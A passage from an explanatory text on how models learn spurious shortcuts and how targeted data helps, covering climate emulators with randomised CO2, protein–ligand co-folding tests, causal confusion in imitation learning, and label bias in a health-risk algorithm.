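where n is a random number between −2 and 2. The central level X₀ was one, two or four times the 1997 concentration of 363 parts per million, with three simulations for each. Around the lowest central level, CO2 could jump anywhere between about 91 and 1,454 parts per million, whatever the ocean was doing. Thirty days gave the stratosphere enough time to come roughly into balance with each new level.

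This is targeted data, and each random draw is an intervention in the simulated world, like the lottery over fertiliser. No real atmosphere would behave this way, but the simulations only had to include warm oceans with little CO2 and cool oceans with a lot of it, so that training would penalise a model that wrongly divided the effect between ocean temperature and CO2.

In 2024, Clark and colleagues had speculated that correcting the speed of ACE2-SOM's response would require building more physics into the model. The 2026 experiment tested one version of that idea as well as the new data.

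The physical addition was a constraint that conserves energy. At the end of each six-hour step, the program adds up the energy that the emulator predicts entered and left the atmosphere. It compares the total with the change in the energy stored in the air and removes any difference by adding the same temperature correction everywhere. The calculation also includes a constant 1.13 watts per square metre to match a small imbalance in SHiELD.

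Clark and colleagues trained eight models, using two random seeds for each combination of with or without the new data and with or without the constraint. Every model used 90 years of simulated weather, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference between the models trained with the new data and those trained without it. The first group used 30 years each of historical climate, settled climates and randomised CO2. The second used 45 years each of historical and settled climates.

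The sudden quadrupling of CO2 gave these results:

| Training data | No energy constraint | Energy constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Historical and settled climates | Atmosphere responds too fast | Response slower, but still too fast |
| The same two sources plus randomised CO2 | Close match to SHiELD | Close match to SHiELD |

With the new data, the emulator approximately conserved energy without the constraint, so the constraint was no longer critical. Clark and colleagues give two reasons why the constraint alone could not replace the new data. It does not ensure that the predicted energy flows are right, so the energy budget can balance even when they are wrong. It also spreads its correction evenly over the globe, although the error may lie in particular places.

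A constraint can convert one error into another. After the quadrupling, the old ACE2-SOM predicted a drop in rainfall of almost 1 mm a day, about ten times the drop in SHiELD. Most of this drop came from a rule that conserves water. Moisture had built up much too quickly in the emulator's atmosphere, and the rule cut the rainfall to keep the water budget balanced.

In the test with a 4 K warmer ocean, the main model, which used both the new data and the constraint, reproduced SHiELD's pattern of warming with a typical error of 0.22 K. It also roughly matched the two older emulators on the tasks they were good at, though ACE2-SHiELD had trained on about 132 years of data and ACE2-SOM on 120.

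Even without the randomised data, a model gave a reasonable trend near the surface when the researchers held CO2 at its 1979 level, although its stratosphere was too cold. Clark and colleagues attribute the general improvement partly to the new architecture and loss function and partly to mixing two data sources. Mixing may have helped because the historical and settled climates pair ocean temperature with CO2 differently, which creates a little overlap. That was not enough for the harder tests. Ten years after CO2 was quadrupled, the model without randomised data had still not settled into the right climate.

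Besides separating the two inputs, the new simulations included CO2 levels up to 16 times that of 1997, while the other data stopped at four times. They also contained sudden changes, which the other data lacked. Clark and colleagues credit the wider range with part of the improvement in the stratosphere, and the sudden changes with the correct speed of adjustment. The experiment shows that the combination works, but not how much of the benefit came from separating the inputs alone.

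### What the simulator supplied

The emulator could learn the separate effects of ocean temperature and CO2 from the new data because SHiELD, which generated the data, already contained the physics behind both. The emulator also learns any errors in SHiELD, and a perfect score in these tests would mean perfect agreement with SHiELD, not with the Earth.

Nobody can collect data of this kind from the real atmosphere, because observations cover only the one history that occurred and the planet's CO2 can't be reset every month. Clark and colleagues leave open whether a purely learned model could both reproduce the observed past more accurately than physics-based simulators do and respond plausibly to conditions that have never occurred.

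The method also covers only the causes that researchers choose to vary. Methane, nitrous oxide and aerosols (fine particles in the air) affect the climate and can change independently of CO2, but none of them is an input to the emulator, so it could not learn their effects from more data with random CO2 levels. The emulator also takes the extent of sea ice as given, although warming melts the ice and the loss of ice adds to the warming.

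The main model had a different weakness in long runs. It stayed stable for 1,000 simulated years in three of four climates, but in year 506 of the other run the winds in its stratosphere fluctuated. The water there dropped to almost nothing within a year, and the air near the surface then warmed by 1.6 K over about eight years. ACE2-SOM had completed runs of the same length in all four climates. Clark and colleagues haven't found the main cause, but further tests suggest that it was neither the randomised data nor the energy constraint.

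Another way to repair the emulator is to calculate the missing effect directly. Clark and colleagues describe a hybrid by Ankur Mahesh and others that uses a physics-based program to calculate how a change in CO2 alters the heating of each layer of cloudless air. The hybrid adds this change in heating to ACE's prediction every six hours. Mahesh and his co-authors also changed the network so that each prediction depended more on nearby conditions. When ocean temperatures were supplied from outside the model, the hybrid produced the expected changes in rainfall and evaporation after a sudden change in CO2.

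The hybrid needs no randomised simulations, and its radiation calculation should work at CO2 levels far from those in training. But it corrects only the mechanism its designers wrote in. Clouds also respond within days to a change in CO2, and the hybrid's calculation assumes a clear sky. The emulator trained on randomised data reproduced the resulting change in reflected sunlight because SHiELD's output contained the effect, even though clouds are not among the emulator's variables. Clark and colleagues add that nobody has shown whether the hybrid stays accurate in long runs where the ocean can warm in response.

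### Lower error without a better response

A study of ocean emulators suggests that researchers cannot avoid this problem by training longer and keeping the version with the lowest error. In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, Subel and Zanna (2026) trained emulators on 3,500 months of a simulated pre-industrial climate, with the Earth's orbit and CO2 held constant. They then gave the emulators the winds, surface heating and sunlight from a simulation of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when a different orbit changed the strength and timing of the seasons.

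This test is difficult because of the new patterns, not extreme values. In each region checked, at most 0.01% of the mid-Holocene temperatures and salinities lay outside the range of the training data, compared with up to 0.7% in a typical warming experiment.

The emulators did well on the changed seasons at the surface of the tropical Pacific, where their predictions had a correlation of 0.84 or more with the simulator's. The emulator trained on the pre-industrial climate did worse on the long-term change in temperature across the whole Pacific, with a correlation of 0.44 and about 62% of the correct strength. At depths of 200 to 1,000 metres around the globe, its correlation with the true change was only 0.01.

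Subel and Zanna then compared copies of the emulators saved at different stages of training. Most had errors between 0.18°C and 0.36°C in the climate they were trained on. Within that range, the error did not reliably predict how well a copy would respond to the other climate. The rank correlation between error and skill in the other climate varied by emulator, from about 0.1 to 0.9 in the Pacific and from −0.5 to 0.7 in the Atlantic. A positive value means that copies with larger errors tended to respond better. Subel and Zanna give the sign little weight because copies from one training run are not independent.

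Late in training, the two emulators trained on the pre-industrial climate lost much of their skill. Their average correlations fell to 0.21 and 0.12 in the Pacific and to about zero in the Atlantic. Emulators trained on the mid-Holocene lost less skill. Subel and Zanna therefore report results from a copy of the pre-industrial emulator saved before the decline. They could identify the decline only because they had mid-Holocene data to check against, which a person forecasting an unknown climate would not have.

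Following earlier work, Subel and Zanna had given their emulators no information about fresh water entering the ocean from sources such as rain, and this omission was an obvious possible cause of the remaining errors. Adding the information raised the correlation in the Pacific from 0.44 to 0.65 and in the Atlantic from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered it in the Southern Ocean from 0.59 to 0.46. When they kept the fresh water at its pre-industrial values during the mid-Holocene test, the results hardly changed. The retrained emulator therefore made almost no use of the change in fresh water, even where it performed better.

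### Binding sites without their binding residues

A drug often works by fitting into a pocket on a protein. *Co-folding models* predict the shape of the protein and the position of the smaller molecule, called the ligand, at the same time. Their main inputs are the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's chemical structure. AlphaFold3 and similar models learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures. Training adds random noise to the atoms' positions and rewards the model for recovering the originals. The target is a set of positions, so the forces that hold the ligand in place affect the score only through where the atoms end up.

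A ligand's position can be predicted from the local chemistry of the pocket, such as its electric charges and the space available, or from the protein's overall resemblance to known proteins that hold similar ligands in the same place. These two clues rarely vary separately in the archive. Related proteins tend to share both a fold and the amino acids that do the binding, and when a ligand does not bind, there is no structure of the pair to deposit. A model could therefore score well by recognising the family and copying the usual position. Reward models have the same lack of overlap if, for example, the longer answer is nearly always the better one.

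Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, separated these two kinds of information. They began with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They identified the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP and made three altered versions of the protein. In the first version, they replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly all the contacts that hold ATP in place. In the second, they replaced them with phenylalanine, a bulky, oily amino acid that fills the pocket. In the third, they replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

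After the glycine change, all four models in the study (AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1) still put ATP in the same place. After the phenylalanine change, some moved it, but two left it entirely inside the pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. Because the training data included CDK2 with ATP, Masters and colleagues repeated the test on a complex it did not include, the protein MEK1 bound to an inhibitor. Three of the four models still kept the inhibitor in almost the same position throughout.

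A larger test applied the three changes to 285 complexes, using only AlphaFold3. A prediction counted as correct if the ligand's atoms were typically within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, 78% were correct for the normal proteins, and between 42% and 52% still had the ligand in its original position after the disruptions. The changes had some effect, but AlphaFold3 still made the error in many high-confidence predictions.

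The amino acids were part of the input, so the models had the information they needed. Masters and colleagues suggest that the models made so little use of it partly because they also look up related sequences and known structures. A search with 11 amino acids changed will very likely return the same results as before, so most of the input stays the same while the chemistry of the pocket changes completely.

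### What nobody measured

Masters and colleagues checked their expectations with physics-based simulations that repeatedly move the ligand in and out of the pocket and estimate how much of the time it is bound. They did not make the altered proteins or determine their structures.

| CDK2 with ATP | Estimated probability of being bound |
|---|---|
| Normal protein | 0.61 |
| Binding residues replaced with glycine | 0.42 |
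| Pocket filled with phenylalanine | 0.00 |
| Residues replaced with dissimilar ones | 0.00 |

The glycine result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because ATP can still bind to the protein's backbone, and a model that leaves it in the pocket may not be far wrong. The other two changes give much stronger evidence. But the reported binding probabilities cover only the proteins CDK2 and glucose dehydrogenase, so the expected loss of binding in the 285 complexes is inferred from chemical reasoning. Some of those ligands may also still bind to some degree.

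The second protein shows that the models did respond to some chemistry. Masters and colleagues attached methyl groups to a glucose molecule to block its hydrogen bonds one at a time. In simulation, the probability of binding fell from 0.91 to 0.81 after one methyl group and to 0.06 after two. AlphaFold3 moved the glucose out of its pocket gradually as the groups accumulated. Chai-1 moved it out completely after the first group, even though it still stayed bound most of the time in the simulation. Boltz-1 left it close to the original site even after the last group.

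Part of the trouble may be that a co-folding model always places the ligand somewhere, and its training examples are structures in which a ligand was present. No position it can output means "this molecule does not bind". The confidence score often stayed high in the 285-complex test, so it was not a reliable warning.

### More structures or more physics

Masters and colleagues conclude that developers should build physical principles into the models, such as the repulsion between atoms that are too close and the forces between electric charges. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, put more weight on the shortage of varied data, though they also want better physics. They built a benchmark, Runs N' Poses, from 2,600 high-resolution complexes that became public after the training cutoff of the four main models they tested.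 They measured how closely each complex's ligand pose and pocket resembled anything in the training data, and found that the models' success rates rose steadily with that resemblance.

Physical difficulty does not explain the failures on unfamiliar complexes. A conventional docking program, which searches for a good fit using approximate physics, did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes when given the correct protein shape. That shape is not normally known in advance, so the result is a check on the benchmark, not a fair comparison with the co-folding models. The co-folding models usually found the right pocket but often misplaced the ligand inside it.

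A comparison of two newer models, Boltz-1 and Boltz-2, partly tests the proposed repairs. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more entries from the archive. When Škrinjar and colleagues tested both models on recent complexes, the extra entries had made more of the test cases familiar, but Boltz-2 did no better on those that remained unfamiliar. The added data benefits chemists whose molecules now resemble something in the archive, but the result does not show that the model has learned a more general rule.

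Boltz-1x leaves the trained model unchanged and adds physics-inspired forces during generation to push structures away from impossible shapes. This fixed most of the overlapping atoms and distorted molecules, but the success rate stayed the same and still depended on similarity to the training data. A structure can have valid geometry with the ligand in the wrong place, just as the climate emulator could conserve energy and still warm at the wrong speed. Boltz-1x uses only limited physical knowledge, so its failure to improve generalisation does not rule out that a model trained on binding energies or simulations of molecular motion could do better.

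Some evidence also suggests that the right kind of data helps. Škrinjar and colleagues found somewhat better results for ligands with more than 100 close relatives in the training data. Many of these are common biological molecules found in a wide variety of proteins, so the archive contains the same chemistry in many surroundings, whereas most drug-like molecules appear in only a few pockets. This fits the idea that variety matters more than the number of entries, although common ligands differ from drugs in other ways.

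### New molecules in a familiar pocket

A large test on one protein gave more favourable results. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) used 551 unpublished structures from a project to develop drugs against Mac1, a part of the virus that causes COVID-19, and 489 of them were clear enough to judge the predictions. AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms, compared with 53% for Boltz-2 and 40% for a docking program. AlphaFold3's accuracy was not meaningfully related to how similar a ligand was to its closest match in the training data.

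This result is compatible with the benchmark because the two studies measured different kinds of similarity. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical structures, while Škrinjar and colleagues compared how ligands sit in their pockets. Two molecules with different structures can sit in much the same way. Public databases also held up to 326 of the group's earlier Mac1 structures before the cutoffs, and the new ligands tended to make the same few contacts with the protein. The Mac1 result therefore shows that co-folding models can handle new molecules in a well-studied pocket, which is a common situation in drug development.

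The models did much worse when the pocket changed shape. In 20 of the Mac1 structures, a protein loop had swung open by about 8 ångströms, and AlphaFold3 predicted none of these openings. It also predicted only 4 of 19 twists in the protein's backbone, and wrongly predicted a twist in eight other cases. The packing of molecules in the crystal may have contributed to some of these shapes. Even so, Kim and colleagues take the results as further evidence that the models learn typical patterns of contact instead of the underlying physics.

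These findings are compatible with the mutation tests. A drug project that makes small changes to a ligand and leaves the protein alone stays close to the conditions of the training data, where copying the family's usual position works well. Similarly, the grain merchant's biased slope gave good forecasts while farmers kept their habits. But a mutation that might make a virus resistant to a drug is an intervention on the pocket, and success on Mac1 is little evidence that a model can predict its effect.

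A protein counterpart to the randomised CO2 data would contain many altered pockets on otherwise unchanged proteins, and measurements of whether and where each ligand binds. Simulations could supply some of these data, but those Masters and colleagues ran estimate binding for one altered complex at a time. Škrinjar and colleagues point to records of failed binding that drug companies already hold, and to OpenBind, a consortium that plans to determine new structures on a large scale.

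Training on records of failed binding would also require changing what the model learns to predict, because a ligand that doesn't bind has no correct position. Boltz-2 already has a separate component that predicts how strongly a ligand binds. Kim and colleagues tried it on hundreds of molecules that docking programs had selected for three other proteins and laboratories had then tested. Its predictions separated the molecules that bound from those that didn't better than AlphaFold3's confidence scores for its predicted positions. On Mac1, however, the predicted strength did not correlate with whether Boltz-2 had placed the ligand correctly, probably because separate parts of the model make the two predictions.

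## Learning from demonstrations without knowing why the expert acted

The climate emulators and co-folding models made errors when researchers changed one input but not another that usually changes with it. A model trained to imitate an expert can cause the same kind of change itself, because once it is in control, its actions affect what it observes next.

### Why copying the last action scores well

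*Behavioural cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats each recorded moment as a separate example, consisting of an observation X and the expert's action. It trains a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, to minimise the average mismatch between π(X) and what the expert did. This objective rewards using any input that helps predict the expert's action, whether or not the expert acted because of it.

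For the car that brakes for its own brake light, suppose that 1,000 frames of driving contain five hazards, and the driver brakes for 20 frames each time. The light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is therefore wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, which makes 10 errors, or 1%. Pedestrians are harder to recognise than a light, so suppose the best rule available from the view through the windscreen is wrong in 20 frames, or 2%. Between these two rules, training would select the brake-light rule because it makes fewer errors. The percentages would be the same with ten times as many frames from the same driver, or on frames held back for testing.

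When the policy takes over, the light stays off because only braking turns it on, and the policy drives through all five hazards. In the recordings, the light indicated a hazard because the driver had already braked for it, but now the light depends only on the policy's last action.

### More demonstrations, with and without the last action

Engineers had reported learners that simply repeated their last steering, braking or acceleration as early as 2006, according to *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022). But de Haan and colleagues (2019) were the first to fully describe the problem as one of mistaken causes.

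They tested it on MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine must rock its way out of a valley, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and on the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task they trained two policies with the same architecture on the same demonstrations. One policy also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra numerical input or as a symbol drawn on the game screen. The other received random noise instead of the number, or the screen without the symbol.

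Policies that could not see the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. When policies were also shown the previous action, they either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or failed completely. In Pong, the policy that could see the previous action was more accurate at predicting expert moves not used in training, but it played worse.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The experiment compared two policies with the same architecture, only one of which saw the car's recent path.

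| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-back expert driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The results vary widely, but the policy with less information did better on every measure of actual driving. Wang and his co-authors had even added disturbances to the expert's driving to make the training data more varied.

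It might seem that a statistical test could pick out the true causes from the recordings. A common test checks whether an input still helps to predict the expert's action once the previous situation and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, measuring the shared information in bits:

| Input | Information about the expert's action | The same, given the previous moment |
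|---|---|---|
| First true cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second true cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (not a cause) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

The test wrongly suggests that none of the three is a cause. Under the game's physics, the previous moment determines the car's present state, so observing that state as well adds almost nothing. Longer recordings would not change this, so the learner needs data that break the usual links.

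### Letting the learner make mistakes

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is the standard way to break those links. The learner acts, an expert says what they would have done in the situations the learner reached, and the learner is trained again on the old and new examples together.

In the braking example, suppose the cloned policy drives for another 1,000 frames in a simulator and meets five more hazards. It brakes for none of them, and an expert marks the 100 frames in which it should have braked. Over all 2,000 frames, the rule based on the light now makes 110 errors, or 5.5%, while the windscreen rule makes 40, or 2%. The loss function has not changed, but the windscreen rule now has the lower loss. If the extra 1,000 frames had come from the expert's own driving, the rule based on the light would still have made fewer errors.

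DAgger therefore collects targeted data, even though nobody designs the conditions in advance. The learner's own mistakes produce frames in which a pedestrian is visible and the light is off, which are rare in the expert's driving. The method takes a great deal of an expert's time, and it is sometimes dangerous while the learner is still making mistakes.

De Haan and colleagues looked for a method that required less help from the expert. They reasoned that the expert doesn't have to teach the whole task again if the only open question is which inputs matter. Each of n inputs either is or is not a cause, so there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. Hopper's 14 inputs give 16,384 graphs, far too many to train a separate policy for each.

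Instead, they trained one network to represent all of these policies. For each training example they drew a random list G of ones and zeros, used it to blank out some of the inputs, and gave the network both the remaining inputs and the list:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here ⊙ multiplies each input by its entry in G, which is one or zero. After training, choosing G gives a policy that relies only on the selected inputs. The original demonstrations are enough for this stage, but not to identify the right G.

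De Haan and colleagues searched among candidate policies in two ways. In the first, they asked the expert about the situations where the candidates disagreed most, then scored each candidate by how well it matched the answers. In the second, they let candidates act for a whole episode and compared their total scores, which requires a measure of success but no expert. In both cases, a simple linear model estimated how much each input helped or harmed, so the search didn't have to try every combination of inputs.

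Using trial runs, the method selected the correct inputs and came close to the performance of the unconfounded policies on MountainCar and Hopper after tens of episodes. GAIL, which trains the learner until its behaviour is hard to distinguish from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to match the method on Hopper. Seeing the previous action did not noticeably harm GAIL, which already learns from its own behaviour in the environment.

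The version that queries the expert improved after a few queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar scores. These gains depend on the trial runs or queries as well as the random blanking of inputs. When de Haan and colleagues used the same network with all its inputs switched on, it improved on the confounded policy in only one of the three Atari games.

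The method is seriously limited because it assumes that causes and nuisances arrive as separate inputs. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's inputs together with a fixed rotation, the score fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Game images don't come as separate variables, so another network first had to compress each one into 30 or 50 numbers, which itself reduced performance somewhat.

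Expert queries did not work on the Atari games. The researchers suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for the score, since a policy can match the expert in most of the selected situations and still lose the game in the others. Trial runs worked better because they measured the score directly. In all these tests, the researchers deliberately added the nuisance inputs, and they left realistic settings for later work.

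### An expert who can see the prize

In the braking example, the pedestrian was visible in the policy's input. Imitation becomes harder when the expert acts on information the learner never receives, such as the blood pressure readings the doctors used, which were missing from the records.

Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. The expert can see it through a window and opens the right door. An imitator has learned from many recordings of the expert, but they don't show the view through the window. In the recordings, the expert opens each door half the time, and the open door always reveals the prize. When the imitator takes over, it picks a door at random and predicts a prize with certainty, though it will find one only half the time. In the notation for interventions,

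P(prize | door 1 opened) = 1, but P(prize | do(open door 1)) = 1/2

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use a version of this puzzle in *Shaking the foundations*, with two boxes, one containing a frog. A sequence model, which predicts each step from all the earlier ones, treats its own past actions as evidence of what the expert knew. The paper calls this mistake *self-delusion*.

The mistake affects behaviour when there is more than one attempt. Suppose the expert now opens the right door 90% of the time, and the prize stays hidden. After each attempt, a bell rings 75% of the time if the door was right and 25% of the time if it was wrong. The imitator happens to open door 1, and the bell stays silent.

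The silence is three times as likely if the prize is behind door 2 as if it is behind door 1, so the odds that it is behind door 1 should fall from 1:1 to 1:3. But in the recordings, an expert who opened door 1 was nine times as likely to have seen the prize there as behind door 2. A model that treats its own choice of door 1 as the same evidence multiplies the odds by 9 as well as by 1/3, and gets 3:1 in favour of door 1.

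| Silent attempts at door 1 in a row | Probability of door 1, treating the attempts as the expert's | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% |

Each failure makes the model assign a higher probability to the wrong door. The calculation is correct for the expert demonstrations, because an expert who kept returning to door 1 would usually have had a good reason.

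A less reliable expert can produce a better imitator. If the expert opened the right door only 60% of the time, the same silence would lower the model's probability for door 1 from 50% to 33%, because the expert's choice would carry less weight. Swamy and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations with five options, where a less reliable expert widened the range of conditions in which behavioural cloning worked. Cloning eventually matched the expert in some settings, but in others it repeated its first choice indefinitely and was right a fifth of the time. Small changes in the reliability of the expert or the clues could switch it from one result to the other.

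Chatbots are also sequence models, and their earlier replies are their own actions. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps claiming cheeseburgers are on the menu after a customer has corrected it. They note that the effect should be small when the conversation contains enough information about the hidden facts.

### What correction can supply

Interactive correction can teach the imitator to respond properly to the bell. During training, the imitator opens a door, and an expert who can see the prize says which door they would have opened next. Because the imitator chose its first door without knowing where the prize was, the prize is behind door 2 in 75% of the cases where door 1 was opened and the bell stayed silent. The expert, who is still right 90% of the time, names door 2 in 70% of those silent-bell cases. By learning to predict these answers, the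 imitator learns to switch doors after most failures.

Ortega and colleagues call this *counterfactual teaching* and compare it with DAgger. They note that when nothing is hidden, DAgger's advantage shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. When information is hidden, using recordings alone creates a bias that a more powerful model or more recordings cannot remove.

Recordings can't replace the expert here. If the imitator opens door 1 but the recorded expert opened door 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened after opening door 1. Switching to a recording that starts with door 1 doesn't help, because the prize may have been somewhere else in that recording. Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem would remain even if the dataset contained every possible sequence. Solving it would require assumptions about what the expert could see.

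Even unlimited correction cannot raise the imitator's chance of opening the right door first above 50%, because nothing it observes beforehand depends on where the prize is. If the bell were equally likely to ring for either door, later attempts would be no better, and the imitator would need a new measurement, such as its own view through the window. Correction also helps little if a wrong first choice ends the game. The guarantees that Swamy and colleagues prove for interactive methods therefore require that the observations eventually reveal the hidden fact and that early mistakes are not too hard to recover from.

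Their experiments with simulated robots fit this account. In one, a running robot had to reach a target speed that only the expert could see, while the learner was told whether the robot was above or below that speed. Adding the last five steps to the learner's inputs made behavioural cloning worse on average. DAgger did not get worse in the same way, and given enough time, it predicted the expert's actions better with the history than without it.

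Another solution is to remove the expert's extra knowledge. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) wanted a robot to open refrigerators when it was unclear which way the door swung. They recorded demonstrations by people who didn't know either, so the demonstrators' first choices reflected no hidden knowledge, and the data contained failed attempts followed by successful ones. A robot with memory learned to try another approach after a failure, while one without memory kept getting stuck.

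### Larger driving and robot policies

The largest robot policies today are mostly *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Scale alone has not solved the problem for these models. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a can of cola instead. The spoon and cola tasks came from different laboratories' datasets, so a policy could guess the task from the look of the scene without using the instruction.

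Xing and colleagues show why the number of episodes is not the main issue. Suppose a training set combines two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no camera viewpoints, and that tasks and viewpoints vary independently within each one. The strength of the link between task and viewpoint is then

4/(C + 4)

where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means that each determines the other. C measures variety, as the sum of the entropies, in bits, of tasks and viewpoints within the two datasets. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the link falls to a third. The number of episodes does not appear in the formula, so a million more from the same setups would leave the link unchanged. Sharing some tasks or viewpoints between the datasets can weaken it further.

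More recent tests show similar failures. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked policies to pick up a visible object other than the one usually paired with the scene. All the policies they evaluated mostly went for the usual object. The instruction affected the policies' intermediate calculations but had little influence on the final movement. Another 2026 study, *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, describes a related failure in a burger-packing task, where policies relied on visual cues instead of tracking which steps they had completed.

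*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) reports that driving systems trained by imitation often do well when scored against recorded driving but much worse when they control the car, and it attributes the drop to causal confusion. The paper's method, which takes more of its training signal from the surrounding scene, completed 48.64% of the routes in a demanding simulated test, significantly more than the earlier systems it was compared with.

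The evidence on memory is more encouraging, though newer policies fail in a different way. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that older policies, which predict a single best action, still copied their previous actions too closely, while diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, made too little use of them. Giving diffusion policies a longer history still lowered their performance unless training also required them to reconstruct past actions.

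Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, report that this extra task helps only under certain conditions. They then tried an even more direct one, adding a loss that trained a simulated robot to predict how many buttons it had already pressed. The robot needed to remember this number to enter a seven-digit password. Its accuracy improved on unseen expert demonstrations, but on the robot's own attempts it fell from 86% to 18%, and the rate of correctly entered passwords fell from 55.5% to 19.0%.

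Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a lack of varied histories in the training data, especially ones that include mistakes and recoveries. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so no one can collect them all. Instead, they use a separate vision-language model to pick out the few moments that matter, such as each button press, and give the policy only those. A clumsy attempt and a clean demonstration then produce much the same input. On real robots, this gave a success rate 70% higher than the best alternative they tested.

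The refrigerator-opening robot with memory provides the best evidence that large-scale training can help. On difficult manipulation tasks that don't require memory, it performed as well as a leading policy without memory, whereas many earlier policies had got worse when memory was added. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues credit much of this to their diverse training data, which included episodes of varying speed and quality as well as internet videos. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) likewise reports that a policy can retain a long visual history without performing worse on ordinary tasks.

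But the training data for the refrigerator robot also included recordings of robots acting under their own policies and human corrections of their mistakes, the kind of data DAgger collects. The researchers did not test how much each type of data contributed, so we can't attribute the result to scale alone.

This robot still performed much worse when its memory was a plain list of past instructions. Human demonstrators usually picked up a bowl on the first try, so "pick up bowl" rarely appeared twice in a row in the training data. When the robot kept dropping the bowl, it produced a list unlike any it had learned from. The researchers fixed this by training the robot to write a short summary of its progress that left out failed attempts.

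## When the target leaves out something people care about

Imitation learners can go wrong even though their target, the expert's recorded action, is a good one. Other models have a target that differs from what people want. More of the same data makes these models better at predicting or achieving the wrong thing, and extra input variables or a more capable learner can add to the harm.

### A health score that predicts cost

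Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who needs one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product of this kind. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

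The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. Race was not an input. At the hospital in the study, patients scoring above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. Doctors decided whether to enrol those above the 55th.

The researchers had the software's inputs and predictions as well as the patients' later medical records, so they could compare the scores with both cost and illness. Their sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White.

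The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Black patients with the median score later cost $5,147 on average, and White patients $4,995. But Black patients with scores at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

The score could predict cost accurately but misjudge illness because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work, childcare, mistrust of doctors and discrimination. The omitted factor is therefore access to care, which affects the *label*, the target value for each training example.

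Suppose a patient's need is the value of the treatment they ought to receive, and

cost = access × need

where access is the share of that treatment they actually get. A patient who needs $10,000 of treatment and gets all of it costs $10,000. Another patient with the same need who gets 80% of it costs $8,000, so a perfect cost predictor ranks that patient lower. To reach the same score, the patient with poorer access would have to need $12,500 of treatment. Records of more patients would improve the estimate of access multiplied by need, but the objective gives the model no reason to separate the two.

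*Label bias* is a systematic difference between the recorded target and the outcome of interest. Random errors in the labels average out as the data grow, but label bias does not. The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients, more than 70 times as many as in the original study. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the manufacturer confirmed the bias, finding 48,772 excess chronic conditions among the Black patients.

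### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's own data, using the same method and inputs for each. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers tested all three on patients whose records they had kept out of training.

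Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group chosen by the total-cost model and 26.7% of the group chosen by the chronic-conditions model. Changing the target nearly doubled their share without any new patients or inputs. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding high-cost patients; its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

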